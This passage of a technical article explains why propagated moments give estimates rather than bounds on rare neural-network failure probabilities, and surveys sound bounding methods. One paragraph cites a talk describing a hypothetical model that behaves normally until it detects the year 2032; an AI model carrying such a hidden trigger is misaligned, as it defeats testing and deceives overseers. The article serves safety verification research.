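| 1 | 0.159 | 0.152 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.0031 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0000042 | 320 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.00000000035 | 92,000 |

Higher cumulants reduce this error but don't remove it. At the threshold of 3, adding the third cumulant raises the estimate to 0.000105, and adding the fourth raises it to 0.00025, still only a fifth of the true probability. The corrected estimate can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With the third cumulant included, the estimated probability that $y$ falls below $-1$ is about $-2\%$.

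In a wide layer the distribution is closer to Gaussian, but the tail approaches a Gaussian more slowly than the middle does. The sum of 400 independent exponential random numbers has a skewness of only 0.1, yet it exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations about 2.5 times as often as a Gaussian does, and by more than six standard deviations about 19 times as often.

Ignoring correlations can cause an even larger error at a moderate threshold. Suppose the average of 16 neurons that all copy $x$, as in the earlier example, must not exceed 1. The violation probability is 0.159, but diagonal propagation computes a standard deviation of 0.25 for the average. This puts the threshold four standard deviations away and gives an estimate of 0.00003, about 5,000 times too low. The output is exactly Gaussian, so all of the error comes from ignoring correlations, and full-covariance propagation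 gives the correct answer. If eight of the neurons copy $-x$ instead, the average is always 0 and the violation probability is 0, but diagonal propagation still gives 0.00003.

After a second nonlinearity, the computed moments are usually wrong too. In the two-layer example $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)$, the output exceeds a limit of 1 when $|x| > 2$, which has probability 4.6%. A Gaussian with the output's exact mean and variance gives 0.87%. Full-covariance propagation returns a mean and variance that are both too small, and a Gaussian with those moments gives 0.13%. The wrong shape makes the estimate about 5 times too low, and the wrong moments lower it by another factor of 6.5.

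The next section covers inequalities that turn an exact mean and variance into a sound bound on the probability of a violation, whatever the shape of the distribution. They don't apply when the mean and variance are estimates.

### Why a safety factor does not help

Multiplying the estimate by a fixed factor, such as 10 or 1,000, does not make it a bound. For the single ReLU, the factor needed is 320 at a threshold of 3 and 92,000 at a threshold of 4, and it grows without limit as the threshold rises. For linearisation, there may be no factor that works. For a ReLU whose pre-activation has mean $-1$ and variance 1, linearisation gives a probability of 0 for a positive output, while the true probability is 16%.

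Moment matching can also overestimate the probability. In Kuang and Lin's network of two Heaviside steps, the second neuron never fires, but the matched Gaussian gives it a 2.3% chance of firing. Multiplying that by 1,000 gives a number above 1, which is useless as a bound on a probability. A fixed factor can therefore be far too small for one network and far too large for another.

Kuang and Lin propose using these methods to find the probability that noise makes a classifier score class $i$ higher than the correct class. They apply a Heaviside step to the difference of the two scores and compute its mean, which they write "can be solved using moment matching". "Estimated" would be more accurate than "solved". If the score difference is approximated as Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the result is $\Phi(m/s)$, the same tail estimate that failed for one ReLU. With many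 classes, the probability that any wrong class wins is at most the sum of these pairwise probabilities, but the computed sum is a sound bound only if every term is exact or itself a sound bound.

### What the theorems cover

Moment propagation has error theorems, but neither of the two main ones, as it stands, bounds the probability of a violation.

Kuang and Lin's theorem covers only averages of smooth test functions, with four bounded derivatives. A violation is a yes-or-no event, and the function that equals 1 above a threshold $t$ and 0 below it has no derivative at $t$. One can try to get around this with a smooth function $h$ that rises from 0 at $t-w$ to 1 at $t$. Its fourth derivative is of order $1/w^4$, so for a small width $w$,

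$$P(Y > t) \;\le\; E[h(Y)] \;\le\; P(\hat Y > t-w) + \frac{c\,d}{w^4},$$

where $Y$ is the true output, $\hat Y$ is the propagated Gaussian, $d$ is the distance that the theorem bounds, and $c$ is a constant.

If the input noise has standard deviation $\varepsilon$, then $d$ is at most $K\varepsilon^4$ for some constant $K$, and the last term is at most $cK(\varepsilon/w)^4$. The output's standard deviation is usually proportional to $\varepsilon$. For a threshold three standard deviations from the mean, $w$ can therefore be at most a few multiples of $\varepsilon$, so the last term doesn't shrink as the noise gets smaller.

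If instead the threshold stays at a fixed distance while the noise shrinks, $w$ can stay fixed, and the inequality gives a bound of order $\varepsilon^4$. This has the form of a genuine bound, but nobody has computed the constant, and the theorem does not cover the ReLU.

This limit of the theorem doesn't mean that the method fails for small noise. In a smooth network the skewness of the output generally shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the Gaussian becomes accurate within a few standard deviations of the mean as the noise shrinks. But the theorem doesn't give an error bound that one could compute for a given network.

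The guarantee in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* has a different gap, because it bounds the squared error averaged over random draws of the weights. If that average is $\delta^2$, then at most 1% of random networks have an error above $10\delta$, but the theorem provides no way to tell whether a particular network is one of them. The theorem doesn't apply to a trained network, because the network's weights aren't drawn from the distribution the theorem assumes.

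The proof also assumes polynomial nonlinearities, so it covers neither the ReLU nor the step function that would mark a violation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues believe the proof would extend to general nonlinearities, including the step, with more work.

Even then, the guarantee would be on the absolute error, but the relative error matters more for rare events. At order 3 and width 256, the typical error should be of order $256^{-3/2}$, or about 0.00024. If the unknown constant were 1, the error would be about 240 times larger than a violation probability of one in a million.

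### A hardness result

A better theorem could close some of these gaps, but no fast method can be accurate on every network unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025) prove this in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* for the average output of a ReLU network over a cube of inputs, even when the algorithm can read all the weights.

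Their proof converts Boolean satisfiability problems into networks. Such a problem has $n$ variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_3$". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis states, roughly, that when clauses may be long, no algorithm is much faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments. It is unproven, but most researchers believe it.

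The construction turns each variable into an input between 0 and 1. It uses a ramp, which two ReLU neurons can compute. The ramp is 0 for inputs up to one half, rises steeply to 1 just above one half, and stays at 1.

1. The first hidden layer applies the ramp to each variable or its negation, $1 - x_i$, in each clause.
2. The second adds these values within each clause and applies the ramp again, which gives 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 if all are 0.
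3. The third subtracts the number of failed clauses from 1 and applies the ramp once more.

At a corner of the cube, where every input is 0 or 1, the network outputs 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. If the formula has no solution, then for any point in the cube, some clause fails at the nearest corner, so every term in that clause is at most one half at the point itself. The ramp then sets the clause to 0, so the network outputs 0 on the whole cube. If the formula has a solution, the network outputs 1 on a smaller cube at the solution's corner, with sides slightly shorter than one half, so the network's average output over the full cube is at least about $2^{-n}$.

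If the output is required to stay at 0 and the input is uniform on the cube, the violation probability is 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and at least about $2^{-n}$ otherwise. With 50 variables, $2^{-n}$ is about one in $10^{15}$. At that probability, random sampling would need about $10^{15}$ runs to see a violation, which is roughly as slow as trying every assignment. Sampling for $N$ computational steps gives an error proportional to $N^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, and Feischl and colleagues show that, under the hypothesis, no algorithm has a better exponent on every network with three hidden layers.

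Having few inputs doesn't avoid this limit if the network is deep. For a network with a single input, Feischl and colleagues add layers that repeatedly fold the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, so that one number encodes all $n$ variables. The same limit then holds for networks whose depth grows in proportion to $\log N$.

The theorem covers uniform inputs on a cube and, when the number of inputs is fixed, other bounded regions. The construction also seems to carry over to Gaussian inputs. Multiplying each Gaussian input by a large number, adding one half, and clipping the result to $[0, 1]$ with ReLUs puts almost all of the probability on the corners of the cube, with about $2^{-n}$ on each.

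Means and covariances don't determine the probability that several conditions all hold. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each true or false, independently and with equal probability, and consider the conditions $x_1 \neq x_2$, $x_2 \neq x_3$ and $x_1 \neq x_3$. Each condition holds with probability 1/2 and any two are independent, so their means and covariances are the same as for three separate fair coin flips. Three coins all land heads with probability 1/8, but the three conditions all hold with probability 0, because two of the three values must agree. A method that keeps only the means and covariances of the conditions must return the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

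There is also a simpler argument against a universal safety factor. Full-covariance propagation takes polynomial time. If its estimate were always within a fixed factor of the true violation probability in both directions, the estimate would be 0 exactly when the formula has no solution. The method would then solve satisfiability in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

The hardness result leaves a good deal open:

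- It excludes a better exponent on every network, but not a better constant or faster methods for special classes. Feischl and colleagues themselves give fast algorithms for networks with one hidden layer, where the average output is a sum of one-neuron averages. With two hidden layers, their lower bound is weaker.
- It doesn't exclude sound bounds. The number 1 is a sound bound on any violation probability and takes no time to compute. The difficulty is to be tight and fast on every network at once, so a verifier can be sound if it is allowed to be slow or loose on some networks.
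- Its hard networks are deliberately built. Feischl and colleagues tested quasi-random sampling on functions resembling their hard cases and found that it didn't work reliably. For randomly initialised tanh networks, by contrast, they cite a 2026 result by Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber that suitable quasi-random points beat the rate of ordinary sampling. They take this as a sign that typical random or trained networks are much easier.

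Cumulant propagation does not contradict the limit. On wide random networks it is faster than sampling by a factor of the width, but the time both methods need still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the target error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Its guarantee also holds only on average over random networks.

### Rare events that propagation estimated well

The best evidence for propagated probabilities comes from the same paper on wide random networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3, so that the mean output is the probability of exceeding the threshold. They used factorised cumulant propagation at order 3, which took about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network.

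They grouped the cases by the size of the true probability, to the nearest power of ten, and divided the root mean squared error in each group by the root mean squared probability. Always estimating 0 gives an error of exactly 100%. Sampling with 5,695 runs does worse than that once the probability falls below 1/5,695, or about 0.00018, because a single hit then gives a large overestimate.

Cumulant propagation had an error below 30% at probabilities of about two in a million. It was more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million. At the smallest probabilities, no method did much better than always estimating 0.

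Comparing cumulant propagation with the alternatives helps explain why it worked. One method estimated the mean and variance of the step's input from samples and then assumed a Gaussian. It performed about as well as propagating means and variances, so most of the error came from leaving out the third and higher cumulants, as with the single ReLU. Another method also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better, but cumulant propagation did better still, so it must have computed the cumulants more accurately than sampling did.

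This is strong evidence that propagation can estimate rare events in wide random networks at probabilities that comparable sampling can't reach. It covers one width, one depth and one threshold, and isn't direct evidence about trained weights.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied trained networks, but with methods that start from samples. Their models were transformers with one, two or four layers. The input was a random string of tokens (words or word fragments), drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. The event was that the model gave one particular token the highest score as the next token. They chose tokens for which this event had a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each method 65,536 model runs, too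 few to see most of these events even once.

They compared two kinds of method, importance sampling and extrapolation. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that favours the rare output, then reweights the results to correct for the change. Extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values or scores and estimates the probability from its tail. The simplest version fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

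A more elaborate method splits the last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair every sample of one part with every sample of the other, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

Importance sampling did best, and both kinds of method beat plain sampling. To score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$, Wu and Hilton used the loss $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which penalizes underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. This suits safety work better than squared error, which is close to zero for both mistakes when $p$ is very small.

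There are two reasons for caution. First, each method's raw outputs were adjusted with a curve fitted to minimise this loss, and that fit uses the true probabilities, which are unknown in a real application. Second, the reference values came from about 4.3 billion runs, so a token with probability $10^{-9}$ appeared only about four times, and its reference value is uncertain by roughly half.

Treating uncorrelated parts as independent is risky. For a standard Gaussian $x$, the numbers $x$ and $|x|$ are uncorrelated, although $x$ determines $|x|$. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models' internal values have heavy tails, which can remain after correlations are removed, and that the resulting errors for rare events are mainly overestimates. For the rarest targets, however, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the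 output, so its estimate is 0. The direction of the error therefore depends on the method and the target in language models too.

Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the bad output. A method that works from the distribution of internal values doesn't need to find such an input, so there may be no example to show that its estimate is wrong.

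### From many networks to one

If an estimate is within 30% of the true value on average over many random networks, it is useful for deciding which networks deserve a closer look. But a sound bound has to hold for the network that someone plans to deploy, and an average over other networks can't establish that.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used 205 random seeds across seven groups of probabilities, an average of 29 per group. Even if an estimate had not been badly wrong in any of 205 independent networks, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it is badly wrong in fewer than 1.5% of such networks. To apply that limit to a deployed network, one would also need reason to believe that the network resembles the random ones.

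Choosing the network with the lowest estimate makes underestimation more likely. If 1,000 candidate networks all have the same true violation probability, and the logarithm of each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.3 (roughly 30%), the lowest estimate will typically be about 2.6 times too low. An engineer who picks that network gains no safety, because the true probabilities are all equal.

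Training against the estimate is a stronger form of the same selection. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest lowering the propagated probability of a dangerous event by gradient descent, which could teach a network to avoid an event that never occurs in training. This may well work, but gradient descent can also lower the estimate by moving the weights to where the approximation underestimates the probability. Wu and colleagues list trained and adversarially chosen networks as open problems, and expect methods for them to need access to the training or selection process.

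Sampling estimates these small probabilities much less accurately than propagation does, but it gives a guarantee for the network being tested. If 5,695 independent runs show no violation, the violation probability is below 0.0008 with 99% confidence, whatever the weights are. With the same number of operations, cumulant propagation may estimate the probability at two in a million and be right to within 30%, but it gives no confidence level for that estimate. Confirming by plain sampling that the probability is below 1.8 in a million would take about 2.6 million runs without a violation, about 460 times the computation.

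## What has to be added to get a bound

For one ReLU neuron with a limit of 3, the matched Gaussian gave a violation probability of 0.0000042, while the true value is 0.00135. Its mean and variance were exact, so one remedy is to keep them and drop the assumption that the distribution is Gaussian, but the bound then has to hold for the worst distribution with that mean and variance.

### Inequalities that hold for any shape

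Let $Y$ have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the limit $c$ lie a distance $t = c - \mu > 0$ above the mean. For any $s \ge 0$, the square $(Y-\mu+s)^2$ is at least $(t+s)^2$ whenever $Y \ge c$. The probability of that event is therefore at most the average of the square divided by $(t+s)^2$, which is $(\sigma^2+s^2)/(t+s)^2$. This is smallest at $s = \sigma^2/t$, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

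$$P(Y \ge c) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (c-\mu)^2}.$$

For the neuron, the bound is $0.341/(0.341+2.601^2) = 0.048$. This is sound, but about 36 times the true probability. The mean and variance alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a variable that takes the value 3 with probability 0.048 and the value 0.268 otherwise has the same mean and variance as the neuron's output.

If a limit lies $k$ standard deviations above the mean, the probability of exceeding it is at most $1/(1+k^2)$. Certifying a violation probability of at most 1% therefore requires a limit about ten standard deviations above the mean, and certifying one in a million requires about a thousand.

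Higher moments help. If $Y$ is never negative, then $P(Y \ge c) \le E[Y^k]/c^k$ for every $k$, by the same argument.

| What we know exactly about the neuron's output | Bound on the probability of exceeding 3 |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.133 |
| Mean and variance | 0.048 |
| Fourth moment | 0.019 |
| Ninth moment (the best single choice) | 0.0078 |
| Full distribution | 0.00135 |

These moments are easy to compute for a single neuron, but the fourth moment of a layer's output involves averages of products of four neurons. The closed forms in the two 2026 papers only cover products of up to two.

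Cantelli's inequality requires the true mean and variance. If we can only prove that the mean is at most $m < c$ and the variance is at most $v$, then $v/(v+(c-m)^2)$ is still a sound bound, because it increases with both $m$ and $v$. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, a Gaussian input and a linear output, the formulas of Thompson and McCrory give the exact mean and variance, so we only need to bound the rounding and numerical integration errors. Their battery network has this form, so an engineer could prove a limit on how often noise alone pushes the health estimate below the scrapping level, provided that the input noise is Gaussian with the stated covariance.

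With more hidden layers, the propagated moments are approximations without error bounds, and applying Cantelli's inequality to them can give a value below the true probability. Take the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-3)$ with a standard Gaussian input, and require that the output never exceed 0.5. The true violation probability is $P(|x| > 3.5) = 0.00047$. Full-covariance propagation, with every single-layer formula exact, gives a variance of 0.0000053, from which Cantelli's inequality gives 0.000021, which is 22 times too low. With the true mean and variance, the inequality gives 0.0016, a valid bound. Diagonal propagation can fail even without a nonlinearity. In the earlier average of 16 copies of $x$, with a limit of 1, it gives 0.059 when the true probability is 0.159.

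Kuang and Lin's error theorem gives only the order of the error, not a number, so it doesn't supply the missing interval.

### Using a limit on the slope

A network is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never moves the output by more than $Lr$. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the output $f(x)$ is a single number, a standard concentration inequality says that

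$$P\big(f(x) - E[f(x)] \ge t\big) \le \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2L^2}\right).$$

The number of inputs doesn't appear in the bound. For Gaussian inputs with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the bound uses the Lipschitz constant with respect to $u$, where $x = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}u$ and $u$ is standard Gaussian.

A ReLU has $L=1$, so the one-neuron bound is $\exp(-2.601^2/2) = 0.034$, only a little better than Cantelli's. The difference is much larger with a limit of 6, where Cantelli's inequality gives 0.011, the Lipschitz bound gives $1.5\times10^{-7}$, and the true probability is about $10^{-9}$.

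The inequality requires a proved value of $L$. For a ReLU network, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms (the most each matrix can stretch a vector) is always valid but often too large. For the two-neuron network that computes $|x|$, the product is $\sqrt2 \times \sqrt2 = 2$, while the true constant is 1. Doubling $L$ replaces the bound by its fourth root, so a bound of 0.034 would become 0.43.

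It also needs a proved upper limit on the mean. One such limit is the output at the mean input plus $L$ times the average length of the noise vector. For the single neuron, this limit is 0.798, which raises the bound from 0.034 to 0.089. For an image with independent noise in 3,072 pixel values, the average length is about 55 times the standard deviation of the noise in each value, so the limit is usually too loose to be useful.

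Sampling can replace that limit. The average of $N$ independent runs is a Lipschitz function of all the noise, with constant $L/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 runs and $L=1$, the true mean is therefore less than 0.030 above the sampled mean with 99% confidence. For the neuron with a limit of 6, the final bound on the probability of a violation would typically be 0.00000018, while 10,000 runs without a violation could only support a bound of 0.00046 at the same confidence. The first bound is tighter because the slope limit rules out sudden jumps between the sampled inputs.

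### A proved distance from the approximation

Another route keeps the approximate distribution but proves how far it lies from the true one. Let $Y$ be the true output and $\hat Y$ the approximation, and suppose that the Wasserstein distance between them is at most $W$. It is then possible to pair the two so that $|Y-\hat Y|$ averages at most $W$. Whenever $Y$ exceeds $c$, either $\hat Y$ exceeds $c-\delta$ or the two differ by at least $\delta$. The second event has probability at most $W/\delta$, so for every $\delta > 0$

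$$P(Y > c) \le P(\hat Y > c-\delta) + \frac{W}{\delta}.$$

With $W = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the last term alone is 1%, more than seven times the neuron's true violation probability. A larger $\delta$ shrinks this term but moves the limit closer to the bulk of the distribution. Even if $\hat Y$ had exactly the right tail, the best choice, $\delta \approx 0.3$, would give a bound of 0.0068.

The 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$ is the square root of the smallest average squared distance. It is never smaller than $W$, but it gives a better last term, $W_2^2/\delta^2$. With $W_2 = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that term is 0.01% instead of 1%.

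One can build such an approximation for the neuron by hand, replacing the Gaussian input with points spaced 0.1 apart from $-5$ to 5 and giving each point the probability of the values nearest to it. The average squared distance between a value and its point is $0.1^2/12 = 0.00083$. A ReLU can't increase distances, so this number also bounds $W_2^2$ at the output. With $\delta = 0.5$, the bound is $0.0054 + 0.0033 = 0.0087$. Spacing the points 0.01 apart lowers it to about 0.0025.

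This conversion loses information because a single average distance does not show where the error occurs. With the coarser grid, no input near the limit moves by more than 0.05, so a violation requires $\hat Y$ to be at least 2.95, which has probability 0.0016. Methods that prove safety box by box, such as that of Li and colleagues, keep track of where the error occurs.

#### Tracking the distance through a layer

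Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, carry a proved distance through networks with random Gaussian weights. At a fixed input, the first pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, so the error starts at 0. Each hidden layer then takes four steps:

1. Merge similar components of the current Gaussian mixture by moment matching, and compute an upper limit on the 2-Wasserstein distance that this introduces.
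2. Replace each remaining component by a grid of points aligned with the main axes of its covariance. The average squared move has a closed form.
3. Apply the nonlinearity to the points, which is exact.
4. Multiply by the random weights. A fixed vector times Gaussian weights is Gaussian, so every point becomes one component of a new mixture.

If $E_k$ is the proved distance before layer $k$, the distance after it is at most

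$$E_{k+1} = L_k\,\big(E_k + \text{merging error} + \text{grid error}\big),$$

where $L_k$ is the steepest slope of the nonlinearity times the root mean square Lipschitz constant of the random linear map. The errors add because Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality. The factor $L_k$ applies to all of them because a later map can stretch any earlier discrepancy. So moment matching is still there, in the merging step, but its error now enters the total.

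In one of the paper's examples, the network has two hidden layers with one neuron each, and the factors are 0.5 and 0.41. Five grid points at the first layer give an error of 0.23, which the factor 0.5 reduces to 0.115. Merging the five components into three adds 0.02. After the second grid and the factor 0.41, the proved distance at the output is 0.12.

Trained networks usually have larger factors. The table gives a sample estimate and a proved bound for the distance divided by the root mean square size of the output.

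| Network (random weights) | Distance estimated from samples | Proved distance |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sine curve, one hidden layer of 64 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| Noisy sine curve, two hidden layers of 128 | 0.011 | 2.48 |
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer of 128 | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
| MNIST digits, two hidden layers of 128 | 0.0013 | 0.45 |
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer of 64, dropout | 0.28 | 0.94 |

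For the mixtures without dropout (a technique that switches neurons off at random), the measured distances are very small, but the proved distances are much larger. To keep the added term $W_2^2/\delta^2$ at 1%, $\delta$ has to be ten times the proved distance. For the second network in the table, this means a safety margin of about 25 times the typical size of the output. Replacing the output by the constant 0 would give a relative distance of about 1, so the proved distance of 2.48 is a weaker guarantee than that constant would give. Only the bound for the MNIST network with one hidden layer is close to useful, and dividing by overall size makes it look better than it is. If the output lies far from zero, 5% of its size can exceed its standard deviation.

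Adams and colleagues prove that adding grid points and components can make the bound arbitrarily small. In the worst case, the number of points needed grows exponentially with layer width, although in their trained networks most of the variance lay in a few directions. They also tried placing the points in a cross along the main axes. This was faster and usually more accurate in measurements, but they have no tractable formal bound for it, so it suits someone who wants a good estimate rather than a proof.

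#### Fixed weights and uncertain inputs

If the weights are fixed and the input is random, step 4 maps each point to a single point. The method then amounts to running the network on a weighted list of inputs and multiplying the grid's error by a Lipschitz constant. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) does this for general nonlinear functions. It places the points where the probability is high instead of covering the whole space, and its test problems include a ten-dimensional model of a neural network. The paper lists moment matching among earlier techniques that either lack correctness guarantees or need too much computation.

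They also drop the assumption that we know the input distribution exactly, and bound the output for every input distribution within a distance $\theta$ of the nominal one. This matters for safety claims because real sensor noise is never exactly Gaussian. Suppose we know only that the distribution of the neuron's input is within a 2-Wasserstein distance of 0.05 from the standard Gaussian. The conversion formula, with $\theta^2/\delta^2$ as its last term, then gives a bound of 0.015 instead of 0.00135. Most of that increase is unavoidable, because moving all the inputs between 2.3 and 3 to just above 3 gives a distribution within that distance for which the neuron violates its limit more than 1% of the time.

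When the same function is applied repeatedly, as in control, the factor $L$ determines whether the error levels off or keeps growing. If each step multiplies the distance by 0.9 and adds a new error $e$, the total never exceeds $10e$, but if each step doubles the distance before adding $e$, the total after ten steps is $1{,}023e$. Figueiredo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions on the function the error converges to a fixed value, so the guarantee can cover an unlimited number of steps. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (2025) extends the approach to systems in which the distribution of the added noise is also uncertain.

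Total variation distance would be easier to use, because it bounds the error in the probability of any event directly, with no $\delta$. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) derives such a bound for mixture approximations of noisy systems. The bound suits systems that receive fresh noise at every step, but in an ordinary ReLU network the spike at zero keeps the output of a neuron with a mean-zero pre-activation at a distance of at least one half from any Gaussian with positive variance. According to the later paper, the 2024 bound also grows linearly with the number of steps, whatever the system's dynamics, so it becomes uninformative over long horizons.

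### Proving that a likely set of inputs is safe

Another family of methods starts from the same Gaussian input but follows a set through the network instead of a distribution. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) takes an ellipsoid that contains the input with, say, 99% probability and computes another that must contain the output whenever the input lies in the first. It replaces each ReLU by quadratic constraints that the ReLU satisfies, such as $z \ge 0$, $z \ge y$ and $z(z-y) = 0$, and uses a convex optimiser to find an ellipsoid that covers everything the constraints allow. If the output ellipsoid lies inside the safe region, the violation probability is at most 1%. For the single neuron, the interval from $-3$ to 3 contains the input with probability 0.9973 and all its outputs are safe,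 so the bound is 0.0027. The approach gets looser with more inputs, because a ball that holds 99.7% of a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian has a radius of 12, and the proof must then cover inputs 12 standard deviations away in any single direction. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies the idea to training variational autoencoders, which draw random numbers internally, and bounds their worst-case error by proving a limit over a chosen set of those random values.

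### Letting samples carry the claim

If $N$ independent runs produce no violation, the earlier rule gives an upper confidence limit of about $3/N$ on the violation probability, at 95% confidence. This is a statistical statement, not a proof. If violations occur, the exact binomial limit replaces $3/N$. For the neuron with a limit of 3, 10,000 runs typically contain about 14 violations, which gives an upper confidence limit of 0.0022.

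Propagated moments can tell the sampler where to look. Kuang and Lin point out that one can propagate the input together with the output, which yields the covariance between them. Under the Gaussian approximation, the average input that puts the output exactly at the limit $c$ is

$$\mu_x + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}\,(c - \mu_y).$$

For the neuron, the covariance is 0.5 and the formula gives a centre of 3.8. The ideal centre is nearer 3, but the moment-matched Gaussian still locates the tail well enough for sampling, even though its tail probability was wrong by a factor of 320. With 10,000 runs, importance sampling from a Gaussian centred at 3.8, with each violation reweighted as before, estimates the probability with a standard error of about 2%, against 27% for plain sampling.

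The guide can also miss a region where the network breaks its limit. If the network also broke its limit for $x < -3$, a sampler centred at 3.8 would almost never draw such an input, so its estimate would be half the true probability, with a misleadingly small standard error. Drawing half of the inputs from the original distribution protects against this, because no weight can then exceed 2. But it gives up much of the gain, since a region that the guide overlooks can still hold a probability of about $3/N'$, where $N'$ is the number of plain draws. Removing that term requires a proof that the region is safe.

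Correcting the sampled output with the propagated means of an early layer, as some contest entries did, is riskier for a safety claim. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the participant hyojun_kwon used layer 6 this way and reduced the error by a factor of 2.39 on networks held out from the fitting. But the propagated means are slightly wrong, and drawing more samples does not remove the error they introduce. Kwon described this as a bias problem that looks like variance reduction. The same correction made the result slightly worse at the first layer, where exact means are available.

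Another team used a quick diagonal pass to find neurons whose mean lay more than three standard deviations below zero, and treated them as permanently off. That is sensible for estimating an average output, but a Gaussian pre-activation with its mean three standard deviations below zero is still positive with probability 0.00135, so the shortcut discards events as rare as the violation in the one-neuron example. If the claim is to rest on the samples, the propagated moments may be used to choose where to sample but should not contribute a number to the result.

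There is a limit to how small a probability sampling can detect, and no guide removes it entirely. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, describes catastrophic failures that are too unlikely for random sampling to detect but may become much more likely when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A million test runs with earlier dates would support an upper limit of three in a million on the probability of failure for those dates, but no limit for 2032.

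### Certifying the recursion does not certify the network

Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper limit through every operation, so the true result of a calculation provably lies between them. Applied to moment propagation, it bounds the result of the recursion but not the error from treating each layer's output as Gaussian. Even if it enclosed the matched-Gaussian estimate for the neuron, 0.0000042, to 30 correct digits, the estimate would still be 320 times too low.

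*The non-Gaussianity wall at depth 32, measured with certificates*, a contest entry that the census attributes to jonah_butterbaugh, describes full-covariance propagation through 32 layers with a proved enclosure for each pair formula. The assembled calculation agreed with 30-digit reference values to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Against 400,000 random runs of the networks, its mean squared error was $9.61 \times 10^{-5}$, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01, or about five million times the arithmetic error. The write-up attributes the remaining error to third and higher cumulants, which no recursion on means and covariances can represent.

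Such an enclosure also certifies the network's moments only at the first hidden layer, where the recursion is exact. From the second hidden layer on, a proof also needs a bound on the error of the Gaussian replacement, which the merging and grid terms of Adams and colleagues track.

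## How to tell an estimate from a verification result

Most moment-propagation papers state their assumptions, and it is hard to find a clear case of one presenting an estimate as a proof. Readers mistake estimates for proofs more often, because words that correctly describe the calculation also sound like they describe the result.

### Words that describe the calculation

Wright and colleagues call their covariance series an "exact analytic solution" for neurons with Gaussian inputs. They then assume Gaussian inputs at every layer "to make the problem tractable", and write that the full algorithm lets one "analytically estimate" the output's mean and covariance. These statements are accurate, but the paper's title describes the work as an analytic solution to covariance propagation in neural networks and leaves out the Gaussian assumption.

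The word "exactly" can mislead in the same way. According to *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, Gaussian perturbations make the linearised network's output "exactly Gaussian". This applies to the linearised network, and the real network's output may have a quite different distribution. *DSP-Reg* (2026) states the covariance formula for a linearised network as a theorem, although the theorem's conclusion is an approximation (≈) with no error bound. The paper uses the formula to regularise training, where a rough estimate does little harm.

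A deterministic method uses no random numbers, so it returns the same answer every time. Sampling results usually come with a standard error. Propagated results have none, because their error is the same in every run. Readers can easily mistake a result without an error bar for an exact one.

Kuang and Lin list two tasks for moment matching, to compute the moments and to "certify that the true post-activation distribution is approximately Gaussian". Their theorem gives only the rate at which the error shrinks with the input noise, so "certify" is too strong, as "solved" was for misclassification probabilities.

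### Plots and 95% bands

A common check is to draw the propagated Gaussian over a histogram of sampled outputs. If the output is Gaussian, only about three of 1,000 samples lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. The plot can therefore be used to check the mean, the variance and the middle of the distribution, but not the probability of a five-standard-deviation event.

The 95% band, 1.96 standard deviations on each side of the mean, has a similar problem. For the ReLU of a standard Gaussian, the band computed from the exact mean and variance runs from $-0.75$ to 1.54. It contains 93.9% of the outputs, which would look reassuring in a test. But the other 6.1% all lie above the band, compared with 2.5% for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If we know only that the mean and variance are exact, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the band contains at least 74%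 of the outputs.

### Where a certified radius comes from

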